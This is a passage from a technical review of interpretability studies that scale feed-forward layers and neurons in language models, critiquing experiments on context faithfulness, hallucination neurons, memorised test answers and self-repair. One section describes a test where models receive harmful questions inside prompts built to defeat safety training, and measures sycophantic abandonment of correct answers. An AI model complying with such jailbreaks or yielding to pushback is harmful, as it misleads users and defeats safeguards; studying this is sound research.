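Huang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the selected FFNs in Llama 3 8B by α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, without fine-tuning, and measured the NLL of the unfaithful answers. The NLL rose steadily as α fell from 1 to 0, and it dropped below its normal level at α = 1.25. Almost any damage to a model would raise the NLL, as with Sun and colleagues' tenfold test, but general damage would be unlikely to cause the drop at 1.25. This suggests that the selected FFNs normally make these answers more likely.

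The effect on faithful answers is harder to establish because the paper's appendix describes it twice and the descriptions conflict. In one, the NLL of faithful answers fell as α fell and rose moderately at α = 1.25; in the other, it rose mildly as α fell. The first result would be strong evidence, because lowering α would then make faithful answers more likely and unfaithful answers less likely. In the second, lowering α makes both less likely, and only the size of the effect differs. A weakened model could produce that difference if the passage was in the prompt, because it could still copy a faithful answer from the passage, while an unfaithful answer is usually not there to copy.

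The test also has no control that turns down other FFNs by the same factor. Another useful check would have been to measure the NLL of the passage's answer to the conflict questions. If suppression made the remembered answer less likely and the passage's answer more likely on the same question, general damage would be a poor explanation.

The team measured context recall and memory recall at different values of α. Memory recall reflects how well the model's answers match the one it gave without the passage. Without any fine-tuning, lowering α reduced both memory recall and the memorisation ratio, which is memory recall divided by the sum of the two scores. The paper takes the lower ratio as evidence that suppression did not harm the use of context, but this doesn't follow, because the ratio can fall even when context recall falls too. If memory recall fell from 11 to 4 and context recall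 from 63 to 40, the ratio would fall from 15 to 9 per cent even though the model answered far fewer questions correctly.

### Suppression and fine-tuning apart

After suppressing the FFNs completely (α = 0), ParamMute fine-tunes the model on 32,580 questions from the training sets of the same six collections. The training minimises two losses. The first is the NLL of the correct answer given the question and the passage. The second compares the answer's probability with and without the passage:

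max(0, γ − log P(answer | question, passage) + log P(answer | question))

The margin γ rises from 1 to 5 during training. At 5, this loss reaches zero only if the passage makes the answer at least e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. The model can achieve that by using the passage better or by making the answer less probable without it, so this training discourages recall even when every α is 1. The paper presents the finished model's very high perplexity without a passage as evidence that it relies on retrieved text, but the second loss directly rewards that high perplexity.

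The table compares the two steps using average scores from the paper's ablations on the CoFaithfulQA conflicts. Ordinary fine-tuning uses passages and correct answers but not the second loss.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.79 | 6.84 |
| ParamMute's fine-tuning only | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Suppression only | 68.57 | 6.32 |
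| Suppression and fine-tuning | 69.54 | 6.18 |

Either fine-tuning or suppression alone achieves most of the improvement. After fine-tuning, suppression raises context recall by less than 0.1 points and lowers memory recall by 0.8 points. Suppression alone raises context recall by a surprisingly large 5.2 points. This gain is better evidence for the team's account than the NLL test, because a model that was merely damaged should answer fewer questions from the passage.

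In the paper's headline results, the finished system improves context recall over the unmodified model by 6.17 percentage points on CoFaithfulQA and 54.63 on ConFiQA, whose passages have been altered to contradict known facts. On ConFiQA, recall rose from 15.2 to 69.8, but ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 67.1, so at most 2.7 of the 54.63 points depend on anything specific to ParamMute. A rival method that adds passages with false facts to the training data scored slightly higher, at 71.0, but also had higher memory recall. Another table in the paper lists the unmodified model's ConFiQA recall as 22.5, which would reduce the gain to 47.3 points.

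To test whether the choice of FFNs mattered, the team repeated the procedure with other parts of the model removed.

| Part removed | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Selected FFNs | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Attention in the same layers | 68.35 | 6.81 |
| Attention and FFNs in the same layers | 62.52 | 6.03 |
| FFNs in middle layers | 67.11 | 6.85 |
| FFNs in random layers | 67.65 | 7.20 |
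| FFNs in bottom layers | 62.29 | 7.15 |

Removing the selected FFNs was the only change that clearly lowered memory recall without also lowering context recall. Removing random FFNs slightly lowered both scores. This control, which the NLL test lacked, supports the claim that the selected layers differ from the rest. However, the difference in memory recall is about one point, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary across training runs. Fine-tuning after each removal may also have compensated for the missing part, so these scores don't isolate what each part originally did.

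The finished model could still recall facts without the eight missing FFNs. Huang and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and found that it had given its remembered answer in 11. For eight of those 11 questions, it gave the same wrong answer in all five further attempts. The other FFNs and the attention heads must therefore have been able to supply some remembered answers consistently.

### Removing a sliding window of FFNs

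Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, looked for FFNs that matter for factual words by removing seven neighbouring ones at a time. They used questions from TriviaQA that a model had answered correctly without a document, and measured the effect of each removal on the right answer:

signal = log P(answer, intact model) − log P(answer, without the seven FFNs)

Removing layers 12 to 18 caused the largest drop in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though the effect was more spread out in Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral 7B, the largest drop came from removing layers 20 to 26. The team then calculated the signal for every word in the models' correct responses. It was high for answers, names and numbers, and close to zero for function words such as "the" and "of".

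The function words are a useful control because they show that the model could still write some ordinary text without the seven FFNs. But they are also easy to predict from the surrounding words, so many parts of the network could produce them if one part fails. A fairer comparison would use words that are hard to predict but require no stored fact, such as a name copied from the prompt or an unusual adjective.

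The size of the effect is also a reason to interpret it cautiously. In a comparison of components, removing FFNs lowered the log-probability of right answers by 9.6 on average, which typically makes an answer about 15,000 times less likely. Removing attention lowered it by 3.9, and removing both lowered it by 8.4, less than removing FFNs alone. If the FFNs only contributed stored facts, removing attention as well shouldn't raise the log-probability. Some of the damage may come from attention heads working poorly without the FFNs' outputs, or from replacing those outputs with zero rather than another value.

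The search covered only layers 8 and above, because the team expected earlier layers to handle general language processing. The peak at layers 12 to 18 therefore comes from comparing five overlapping windows within that range. The search could not have detected a reliance on early FFNs like the one Jin and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL.

Layers 12 to 18 also lie below the range that Huang and colleagues identified in the closely related Llama 3 8B. If both methods located stored facts, the ranges should roughly match. The middle FFNs may be needed both to recall facts and to read a passage, so removing them would harm both, as it did in Huang and colleagues' control. The activation gap would then identify later layers that a model can do without when the answer is in the passage, whether or not those layers store more facts.

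Ryu and colleagues use the signal to choose words during generation, in a method called DESCAPE. Running the model a second time without the FFNs at every step would be slow, so a small network learns to predict the signal s for each candidate word. The method keeps several partial responses at once and gives each candidate next word the score

log P(word) − 0.5 × max(0, s − 3) + bonus

where the bonus is 0.3 if s is at least 0.5 and below 3, and zero otherwise. Suppose the model is naming the northern European country with the best school test results, and gives "Finland" a probability of 0.5 and "Estonia" 0.3. If s is 5 for "Finland" and 2 for "Estonia", the scores are −1.69 and −0.90, so "Estonia" wins.

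The penalty is based on the observation that hallucinated words had unusually high signals more often than other words in the same responses. But hallucinated passages are likely to contain more names and numbers, which have high signals even when correct, and the team did not compare words of the same type. A correct answer with the average signal of 9.6 would receive a penalty of 3.3, equivalent to dividing its probability by 27. On short questions, a correct word that already ranked first still stayed first in 98 to nearly 100 per cent of cases, presumably because the other candidate words received similar penalties.

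On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in generated biographies, DESCAPE raised Llama's score from 47.1 to 67.2, but raised Mistral's and Qwen's by less than one point each. Llama's exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 10.1 to 1.8 per cent, partly because its answers became much longer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the predicted signal gave slightly better overall scores than the true signal in all three models. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on measuring the FFNs' contribution accurately, so it is weak evidence about what they contribute.

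### Making more use of FFN memories

Deng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *InfoSteer*, also treat FFNs as stores of knowledge, but try to make the model use more of that knowledge. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of what the model learned earlier unused. One version of their method replaces the lowest 1 per cent or so of activations in each FFN during fine-tuning with the layer's average activation or a multiple of it. Another leaves the activations alone and adds a reward for spreading them more evenly across neurons. Neither version corresponds to a single α, because each neuron's contribution changes by a different factor.

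Average accuracy was 71.4 per cent for the original model, 72.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.5 with the lowest activations raised to twice the average. Raising more of them to five times the average reduced accuracy to 72.8. Changing only layers 9 to 16 of 24 gave 75.2 per cent, compared with 73.8 for the first eight layers and 72.9 for the last eight. This fits the other evidence that the middle feed-forward layers matter most, but a simple account of recall does not easily explain how the gains varied by type of task.

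| Type of task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With raised activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 66.1 | 68.5 |
| Mathematics | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Linguistic tasks | 77.9 | 78.0 |

Reading comprehension improved as much as knowledge did, although the passage usually contains the information needed for it. If FFNs mainly supplied memories that compete with the prompt, using them more should have made reading comprehension worse. Huang and colleagues reported the opposite relationship, but they removed entire FFN outputs in later layers, whereas Deng and colleagues changed a few activations across the network during training. Both results are possible if FFNs also help a model interpret what it reads.

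It is also uncertain whether the intervention acts on unused memories. The paper describes the lowest activations as minor contributions, but in models with gates the lowest values are the most negative, and these can be large contributions in the opposite direction. Unless the team ranked activations by absolute value, the method would mostly remove strong negative contributions.

Deng and colleagues also measured how evenly activations were spread across neurons as Qwen2.5-7B wrote each token. Activity was spread across more neurons for content words than for commas and function words, similar to the pattern in Ryu and colleagues' signal. But the high-scoring words included non-factual ones from a poem, such as "circuits" and "digital symphony", while an expression copied from the question scored low. These are only a few illustrative examples, but they suggest that broad FFN activity accompanies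 the writing of new content in general.

### What else the suppressed layers were doing

The team trained the model with the eight FFNs in ParamMute at α = 0, then tested it without passages at three values of α to measure how much these FFNs contributed to other tasks. The tasks included GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GPQA (difficult science questions with four options), and CoQA (questions asked in a conversation).

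| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.06 | 29.24 | 50.92 |
| ParamMute, α = 0 | 9.93 | 27.90 | 45.55 |
| ParamMute, α = 0.5 | 54.36 | 28.79 | 52.32 |
| ParamMute, α = 1 | 63.70 | 30.58 | 57.50 |

Huang and colleagues take the lower average at α = 0 as evidence that the method suppresses stored knowledge. But nearly all of the drop comes from mathematics, and school problems require little knowledge of the world. GPQA does require such knowledge, and its scores barely changed, though they were close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing and could not have fallen much. A solution in GSM8K also takes many steps, and a small loss of reliability at each step can ruin the final answer. The short answers in CoFaithfulQA would hardly reveal such damage. Restoring α to 1 recovered the lost accuracy, so suppressing the FFNs caused the drop, and the fine-tuning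 had not erased the model's ability to do mathematics.

Ikeda and colleagues studied the role of FFNs by training models from scratch with FFNs in only some layers. They widened those FFNs to keep the total number of parameters the same. The models had between 285 million and 1.2 billion parameters and 12, 24 or 40 layers. Concentrating the FFNs in the middle 70 per cent of layers worked consistently well. In the largest model, this improved performance over the standard design by 1.29 per cent on average. Placing them in only 10 to 30 per cent of the layers usually made the models worse, even though the remaining FFNs were much wider.

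The same FFN positions mattered about equally for recalling facts and for using context. In the largest model, accuracy improved relative to the standard design by 3.06 per cent on questions about stored facts and by 2.89 per cent on LAMBADA, where a model has to use a whole passage to predict its last word.

The team also scored each layer by how much performance fell in the designs that lacked its FFN. The most important layers were 7 to 18 in the 24-layer model and 5 to 28 in the 40-layer models. The range that Huang and colleagues found, 60 to 85 per cent of the way through, begins inside these regions and extends beyond them. This may help explain why they could remove eight FFNs with little loss of context recall, while removing ten reduced it sharply. The scores are rough because they attribute a poor result equally to all the layers without FFNs.

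Training a model from scratch without some of its FFNs also tests something different from removing them after training. Ikeda and colleagues' largest model did better than the standard design even when it was trained with no FFNs in its first six or last six layers, because the other layers could learn to compensate. Llama 3 8B had trained with all its FFNs, and removing those in the bottom layers reduced context recall to 62.29 even after fine-tuning. A large effect from removing an FFN shows that the finished model depends on it, but the model may need it for reading or arithmetic rather than for facts.

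## Scaling hallucination-linked neurons from zero to three times their value

Removing eight FFNs from Llama 3 8B destroyed most of its ability to do school mathematics. Rescaling only a few neurons should harm such abilities less. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for feed-forward neurons whose activity predicts that an answer is false, and multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. The models answered the training questions without documents, so a hallucination here is a wrong answer from memory rather than a contradiction of a retrieved text.

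### Selecting neurons that predict errors

The team had every model answer TriviaQA questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without saying it didn't know. GPT-4o marked the words that gave the answer, such as a name, rather than filler like "The answer is".

The team then measured how large a part each neuron played in its layer's output. With double bars for the length of a vector, a neuron's share is:

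share_i = ‖m_i·v_i‖ / ‖FFN(x)‖

If the layer adds a vector of length 10 and one neuron's term has length 0.5, that neuron's share is 0.05. The shares don't add up to one. For example, two neurons with terms of length 3 and 4 at right angles produce a vector of length 5, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.8. The measure also has no sign, so a high share does not show whether the neuron makes the wrong answer more or less likely.

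Gao and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer words in wrong answers from the answer words in right answers and the filler in both. These comparisons make the regression less likely to select neurons that respond to any name or any sentence. Training also penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. They call the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons. Across six models, H-neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand feed-forward neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, of which about nine are H-neurons.

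The table shows the detectors' accuracy in four of the models, with the accuracy for an equal number of random neurons in brackets. Half of the test responses were hallucinated, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
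| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

H-neurons beat random neurons in every test except the one on invented entities in Llama 3.1 8B, where they did worse than guessing. The paper describes the detectors as robust on such questions and does not discuss this exception. The very high scores on invented entities may also be easier to achieve than they look. The truthful response to a question about a nonexistent medicine is presumably to admit ignorance, so the detector may only need to tell an answer from a refusal.

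### Four tests of compliance

For the intervention, the team multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by α and measured what they call the compliance rate on four tests:

- **False premises.** The model is asked about something impossible, such as the feathers of cats, and complies if it answers without correcting the mistake.
- **Misleading context.** A passage states invented facts, and the model complies if it chooses the passage's answer.
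- **Pushback.** The user responds to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model complies if it abandons a right answer for a wrong one.
- **Harmful requests.** The model receives 390 forbidden questions, each inside a prompt designed to defeat its safety training, and complies if its response is harmful.

Compliance generally rose with α on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, as the plots suggest, going from α = 0 to α = 3 added about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Gao and colleagues infer that larger models are more robust to the intervention. But they scaled a larger fraction of the neurons in Mistral 7B (0.35 per thousand) than in Llama 3.3 70B (0.01 per thousand), which could explain the difference in slope just as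 well as model size could.

Some curves were not monotonic. In some models, compliance with false premises and harmful requests dropped at intermediate values of α. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, compliance with pushback rose at first and then fell as α increased. The team suggests that strong amplification may push the model's internal features off-distribution. They also show that a neuron's share of its layer's output grows almost in proportion to α, as long as its vector is short compared with the layer's total. The model's behaviour need not be proportional to α, however, because later layers can respond to the change in many different ways.

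### Why compliance and not facts

Gao and colleagues conclude that the H-neurons encode a general tendency to give users what they ask for, and that hallucination is one result, in which the model invents an answer because the user wants one. Scaling the neurons also influenced whether the model helped with harmful requests, which doesn't depend on recalling a particular fact. If the neurons held facts, scaling them should mainly affect questions that depend on those facts.

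The test with misleading passages best supports this interpretation. Sun and colleagues expected amplified FFNs to make a model rely less on its document and more on memory. In this test, amplifying feed-forward neurons made models follow the passage more, even though its facts were false. General damage is also a poor explanation, since a damaged model should get worse at finding the passage's answer. Damage could more easily explain the higher compliance at large α on the other three tests, because a model needs some ability to notice a false premise, refuse a disguised request or defend a right answer.

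The experiment has no control for the scaling. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but do not report scaling random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the 7 to 9 points is specific to H-neurons.

The selection procedure also partly favours the conclusion. To set the strength of the penalty, the team maximised the sum of detection accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the H-neurons suppressed. A set containing neurons that the model needs to recall trivia would have scored worse on TriviaQA, so it is less surprising that the selected neurons don't seem to store facts.

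"Compliance" may also be too specific a name. The detectors still worked on the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and the AUC on TriviaQA was above 0.86 for the Mistral models. A base model mostly continues text, so a neuron that is already informative at that stage might promote definite statements over hesitant ones. Instruction training could then turn this tendency into something that looks like compliance. The team tested only prediction in the base models, so this explanation is untested.

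### Scaling the neurons and counting wrong answers

The published curves for H-neurons don't show how often the models hallucinated on ordinary factual questions, but Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) measured this directly in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* They selected neurons separately for six domains (trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and security flaws in computer code). They then scaled each domain's neurons by α = 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 held-out questions per domain. As a control, they scaled random neurons by the same factors.

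Scaling the hallucination-linked neurons barely changed the hallucination rate. Setting a domain's neurons to zero raised the rate in that domain by 0.0019, or about 7 answers in 3,600. The p-value was 0.316, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. Tripling their values lowered the rate by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons had about zero effect at every α. The p-value and size of the change from zeroing imply a standard error of roughly 0.002, which makes an average reduction of even one percentage point unlikely. However, individual answers could still have changed, with about as many wrong answers becoming right as right ones becoming wrong.

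Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons can help detect hallucinations but not control them, at least when a researcher scales so few of them. A neuron's activity can predict an error without contributing to it. For example, a neuron might respond to obscure names. Models make more mistakes about obscure people, so the neuron's activity would predict mistakes, but silencing it would not give the model any new information about those people. As with any probe, high detection accuracy doesn't show that the neurons cause the errors.

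The detectors also transferred poorly between domains. Across five models, the average AUC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same domain and 0.563 when they came from different ones. Some pairs did better, such as training on science and testing on law, where the AUC was 0.722. In Nemotron 4B, a detector trained on code had an AUC of only 0.210 on moral judgement, which means it usually ranked right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

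Vaddi and Vaddi infer that each domain has its own hallucination mechanism. But many of these errors are not hallucinations in the usual sense. The finance task asks for the sentiment of a phrase, and the code task asks whether a program has a vulnerability. If a model wrongly answers "yes" more often than it wrongly answers "no", neurons that track "yes" will predict its errors on that task. On a task where the model has the opposite bias, the same neurons would predict errors poorly, or even predict correct answers instead. Different answer formats might explain much of the poor transfer.

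Detectors transfer better between sets of factual questions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on TriviaQA answers from Gemma 3 4B. It reached an AUC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions from web searches. A detector trained on biomedical questions reached only 0.626 on TriviaQA.

### Whether the studies conflict

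Gao and colleagues reported changes in compliance, while Vaddi and Vaddi found no change in accuracy, so the results don't contradict each other. The neurons differed too, since Vaddi and Vaddi chose them separately for each domain and didn't divide a neuron's contribution by the length of its layer's output. Their paper doesn't state how many neurons they scaled.

The null result is still in some tension with the explanation that over-compliance causes hallucination, since suppressing H-neurons should then turn some invented answers into admissions of ignorance. But Vaddi and Vaddi counted any response that did not match the correct answer as a hallucination, so replacing a wrong name with "I don't know" would probably have left the rate unchanged. On a task with fixed options, the model had little opportunity to decline. The null result is therefore good evidence that suppression doesn't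 make models more accurate, but much weaker evidence about whether they invent fewer answers.

The same problem affects the intervention by Cavus and colleagues, who scaled 9 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and 7 in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA in Gemma and by 0.9 points on biomedical questions in MedGemma. They take this to confirm that H-neurons have a causal role. If these neurons cause false answers, though, suppressing them should raise accuracy. Accuracy could still fall if suppression made the models more cautious, because their scoring counts an explicit refusal as incorrect, so a model that refuses instead of guessing no longer gets credit for lucky guesses. Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened.

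The control is also less reassuring than the paper suggests. The significance test compares the model with H-neurons suppressed to the intact model, not to the model with random neurons suppressed. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons from the same layers raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than suppressing the H-neurons caused.

Cavus and colleagues give another reason to interpret the effects of zeroing a few selected neurons cautiously. Of the 22 neurons they selected in three runs on Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty makes the classifier keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Refitting it on resampled data produced sets whose overlap (the number of neurons shared by two sets divided by the number in at least one of them) averaged between 0.45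 and 0.69. Zeroing the selected neuron leaves its near-duplicates in place, which could hide its role, as with redundant sets of knowledge neurons.

A larger and more stable set of neurons may have more influence on factual errors. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked Qwen2.5-32B to list academic papers from memory and looked for neurons that predicted a false title. They refitted their classifier on 20 resamples and kept the 224 neurons that had positive weights and were selected in more than 60 per cent of the refits. Setting these neurons to zero raised the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 82.8 per cent, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 59.9 per cent. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain amounts to six or seven titles, though a gain is what we would expect if these neurons help cause false titles.

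### Recall of memorised test answers

A related experiment targets something closer to stored knowledge, a model's suspected recall of test answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved on standard tests after reinforcement learning that rewarded random or even wrong answers. Other researchers suspected that its original training data had contained the test questions and that the extra training only made it recall the answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to locate and disrupt that recall.

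They scored the neurons in each layer by

|m_i| × (1 + c × overlap)

where overlap is the fraction of the correct answer's tokens that appear among the ten tokens the neuron's value vector promotes most, and c is a constant. They scaled the ten highest-scoring neurons in one layer at a time. Layer 18 of 28 was the most sensitive. Suppression there lowered accuracy on the leaked tests by 3.8 per cent, and amplification raised it by 4.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer test that the model is unlikely to have seen, scaling had no systematic effect.

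One example problem asks for an infinite sum of fractions made from Fibonacci numbers, which equals 2. At α = 0.2, the model answered 3. At α = 3, it wrote out partial sums that had already reached 2.519 after 20 terms, then concluded that they approach 2. All the terms are positive, so the sum could not have come back down, and the correct answer did not come from the written calculation. It need not have come from an amplified memory either, because the scoring method gives higher scores to neurons that promote the answer's tokens. Amplifying neurons that promote "2" could produce a "2" without any recall. The same problem arises with knowledge neurons chosen for the final answer of a two-step question.

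A second version of the intervention avoided this problem. A probe in layer 19 first estimated whether the model was relying on a leaked answer. If so, the team halved the activations of the 50 neurons the probe ranked highest in that layer.

| Test | Times the probe triggered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, questions the model learned to answer | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.16% |
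| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH (easy) | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers on the leaked test. Yan and colleagues present the stable results on the newer tests as evidence that the intervention is selective, but the probe never triggered on three of them, so those scores could not have changed. Those three scores show that the probe is selective but provide no information about the neurons. The team also chose MATH-500 questions that the model now answered correctly, so the score started at 100 per cent and any disturbance could only reduce it. The team could have measured how much of the loss comes from disturbance alone by halving 50 random neurons in layer 19 on the same 79 questions, or by applying the intervention to correctly answered questions from the newer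 tests, whether or not the probe triggered.

### What several values of α reveal

The next table compares accuracy at different values of α in two of these studies. The figures from Chen and colleagues are the percentage of titles that were correct when they scaled the neurons linked to false titles.

| α | Chen and colleagues: titles, Qwen2.5-32B | Cavus and colleagues: TriviaQA, Gemma 3 4B | Cavus and colleagues: biomedical, MedGemma 4B |
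|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| 0.5 | 76.5 | not tested | not tested |
| 1 | 76.3 | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 4.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Random neurons | 59.9 | 48.2 | 50.4 |

In both experiments by Cavus and colleagues, accuracy was highest when they left the neurons unchanged. Taken alone, the result at α = 0 would suggest that the neurons support right answers, while the result at α = 2 would suggest that they cause wrong ones. Together, the results fit better with a model that does slightly worse after any disturbance, although differences this small could also be noise.

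For the false titles, most of the drop occurs between α = 2 and α = 4. At α = 4, the model also got every author list wrong and only 2.4 per cent of the document identifiers right, so the amplification had damaged its recall of references as a whole. A test at α = 4 alone would therefore overstate how much the neurons control whether a title is real. The gentler decline from 82.8 to 73.2 between α = 0 and α = 2 is better evidence of what the neurons normally do.

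Sun and colleagues' tenfold test has no such intermediate values, and a slope calculated from a single point would not replace them. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that, for steering vectors, an effect measured at one strength agrees with a slope fitted over many only if the response is linear and proportional, and the fits in that paper rejected this assumption. An average slope can also mislead, because a curve that rises and then falls back, like the one for pushback in Gemma 3 4B, may have a slope near zero even though the neurons have a clear effect.

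It also helps to measure the general quality of the text at every α. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which adds steering vectors for personality traits, the intended trait first became stronger and then weaker as the steering strength increased, while the text became less coherent throughout. A researcher who measured only the trait might attribute its decline to the trait itself, when the model was losing the ability to write.

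Finally, the control also needs to be measured at every scaling value. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a steering study of models that agree too readily with users, plots the effect of ten random vectors at every strength and shows that it varied. Chen and colleagues zeroed random neurons but did not amplify any, so their experiment doesn't show how many titles would have stayed correct if 224 random neurons had been multiplied by four. Testing more settings also creates more chances for a misleading result. Yan and colleagues tested six values of α in each of 28 layers, or 168 combinations, and their accuracies come in steps of 2.5 points, as they would with 40 questions. A few combinations would probably stand out even if scaling only changed at random which questions the model got right.

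## How the rest of the network reacts to removal and amplification

Changing a component's α also changes the input to every later layer, so those layers may add more or less than usual. Any measured effect therefore combines the component's own contribution with the responses of later layers. After a removal, these responses often hide part of the component's contribution. After an amplification, they can counteract the change or go wrong in ways that have little to do with stored facts.

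### Later layers that fill the gap

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this reaction in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which has 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact without the false statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For the model's top-ranked next word, they computed two effects of each attention and FFN layer:

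- The direct effect is what the layer's own vector adds to the word's logit.
- The total effect is how far the logit moves when the layer's output on another prompt takes the place of its real output and later layers are free to respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because a removal takes away the layer's own vector and may also disrupt later layers that relied on it. When the team removed the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 promoted the same word more strongly. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

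Late FFNs also reacted to the removal of an attention layer. They often lowered the leading word's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that had promoted the word was gone. In the middle of the network, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly contributes 2 logits might lower the word's logit by only 0.6. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after removals in earlier layers, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from FFNs. The model had trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

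A small effect at α = 0 is therefore poor evidence that a component does little. Jin and colleagues found that removing late FFNs from GPT-2 XL hardly mattered, but some of those FFNs may have promoted the answer while others suppressed it, so their effects roughly cancelled.

### Amplifying the opposition

The late FFNs' habit of pushing down the leading word matters even more for amplification. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which an early component adds x to a word's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. If the later component is an FFN and a researcher rescales it, the combined push becomes

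x − α·0.7x = (1 − 0.7α)·x

At α = 1, the word gains 0.3x. Removing the FFN raises the gain to x, while doubling its output changes the gain to −0.4x and multiplying its output by ten changes it to −6x. Normalisation would shrink the last figure but not change its sign. The FFN only opposes whichever word has the highest score, but a researcher who saw these results might conclude that it holds a competing memory.

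Opposition of this kind could explain why NLL rose in Sun and colleagues' tenfold test, even if the FFNs recalled nothing. Cases where the model answers from memory despite a conflicting document would help to separate this explanation from recall. Suppose the intact model answers "Warsaw" although the document names Kraków. Amplifying an FFN that recalls the fact should make "Warsaw" more likely, while amplifying one that opposes the leading word should make it less likely.

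Neurons within a single FFN can also push a word's score in opposite directions. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just below the last FFN of Pythia 160M and examined the tokens where that FFN compensated most. The neuron that contributed most to the compensation had usually been lowering the right word's score, and it lowered it less after the removal. The FFN as a whole, however, almost always raised that score. Which neurons compensated also depended on the text, and no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. A researcher therefore can't exclude a fixed set of opposing neurons before rescaling the rest.

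### Compensation by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 7B, while the models processed ordinary text. Later parts of the models again compensated, but generally only partly and very unevenly. They might offset most of the effect of removing a head on one token and none of it on the next, and sometimes they added back more than the head had contributed.

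Some of this compensation requires no reaction from later layers at all. Removing a vector usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that is left. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor afterwards, a word that led by some margin now leads by

(S/S′) × (old lead − the head's contribution to it)

Suppose "Warsaw" leads by 10 logits, the head supplied 0.5 of them, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves a lead of 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The lead falls by 0.31 logits instead of 0.5, so a 2 per cent change in the divisor hides more than a third of the head's contribution.

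The ratio depends on the direction of the removed vector. In the earlier normalisation example, removing an FFN output at right angles to the rest of the stream enlarged the rest by 2 per cent. If the output had pointed the same way as the rest, removing it would have reduced the stream's length from 12 to 10 and enlarged the rest by 20 per cent. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components promoting the same word tend to be aligned, which would make the effect strongest on the tokens where a head matters most.

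They demonstrated this with a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, chosen because it shows the effect clearly. Pythia's layers run attention and the FFN in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after this head. They tested three replacements for the head's output on the 2 per cent of tokens where it most raised the right word's logit. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66 per cent of these tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 98.75 per cent when it was the head's average output, and on 100 per cent when it was zero. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the right word's logit, which would suggest that the head had been lowering it when it had in fact been raising it.

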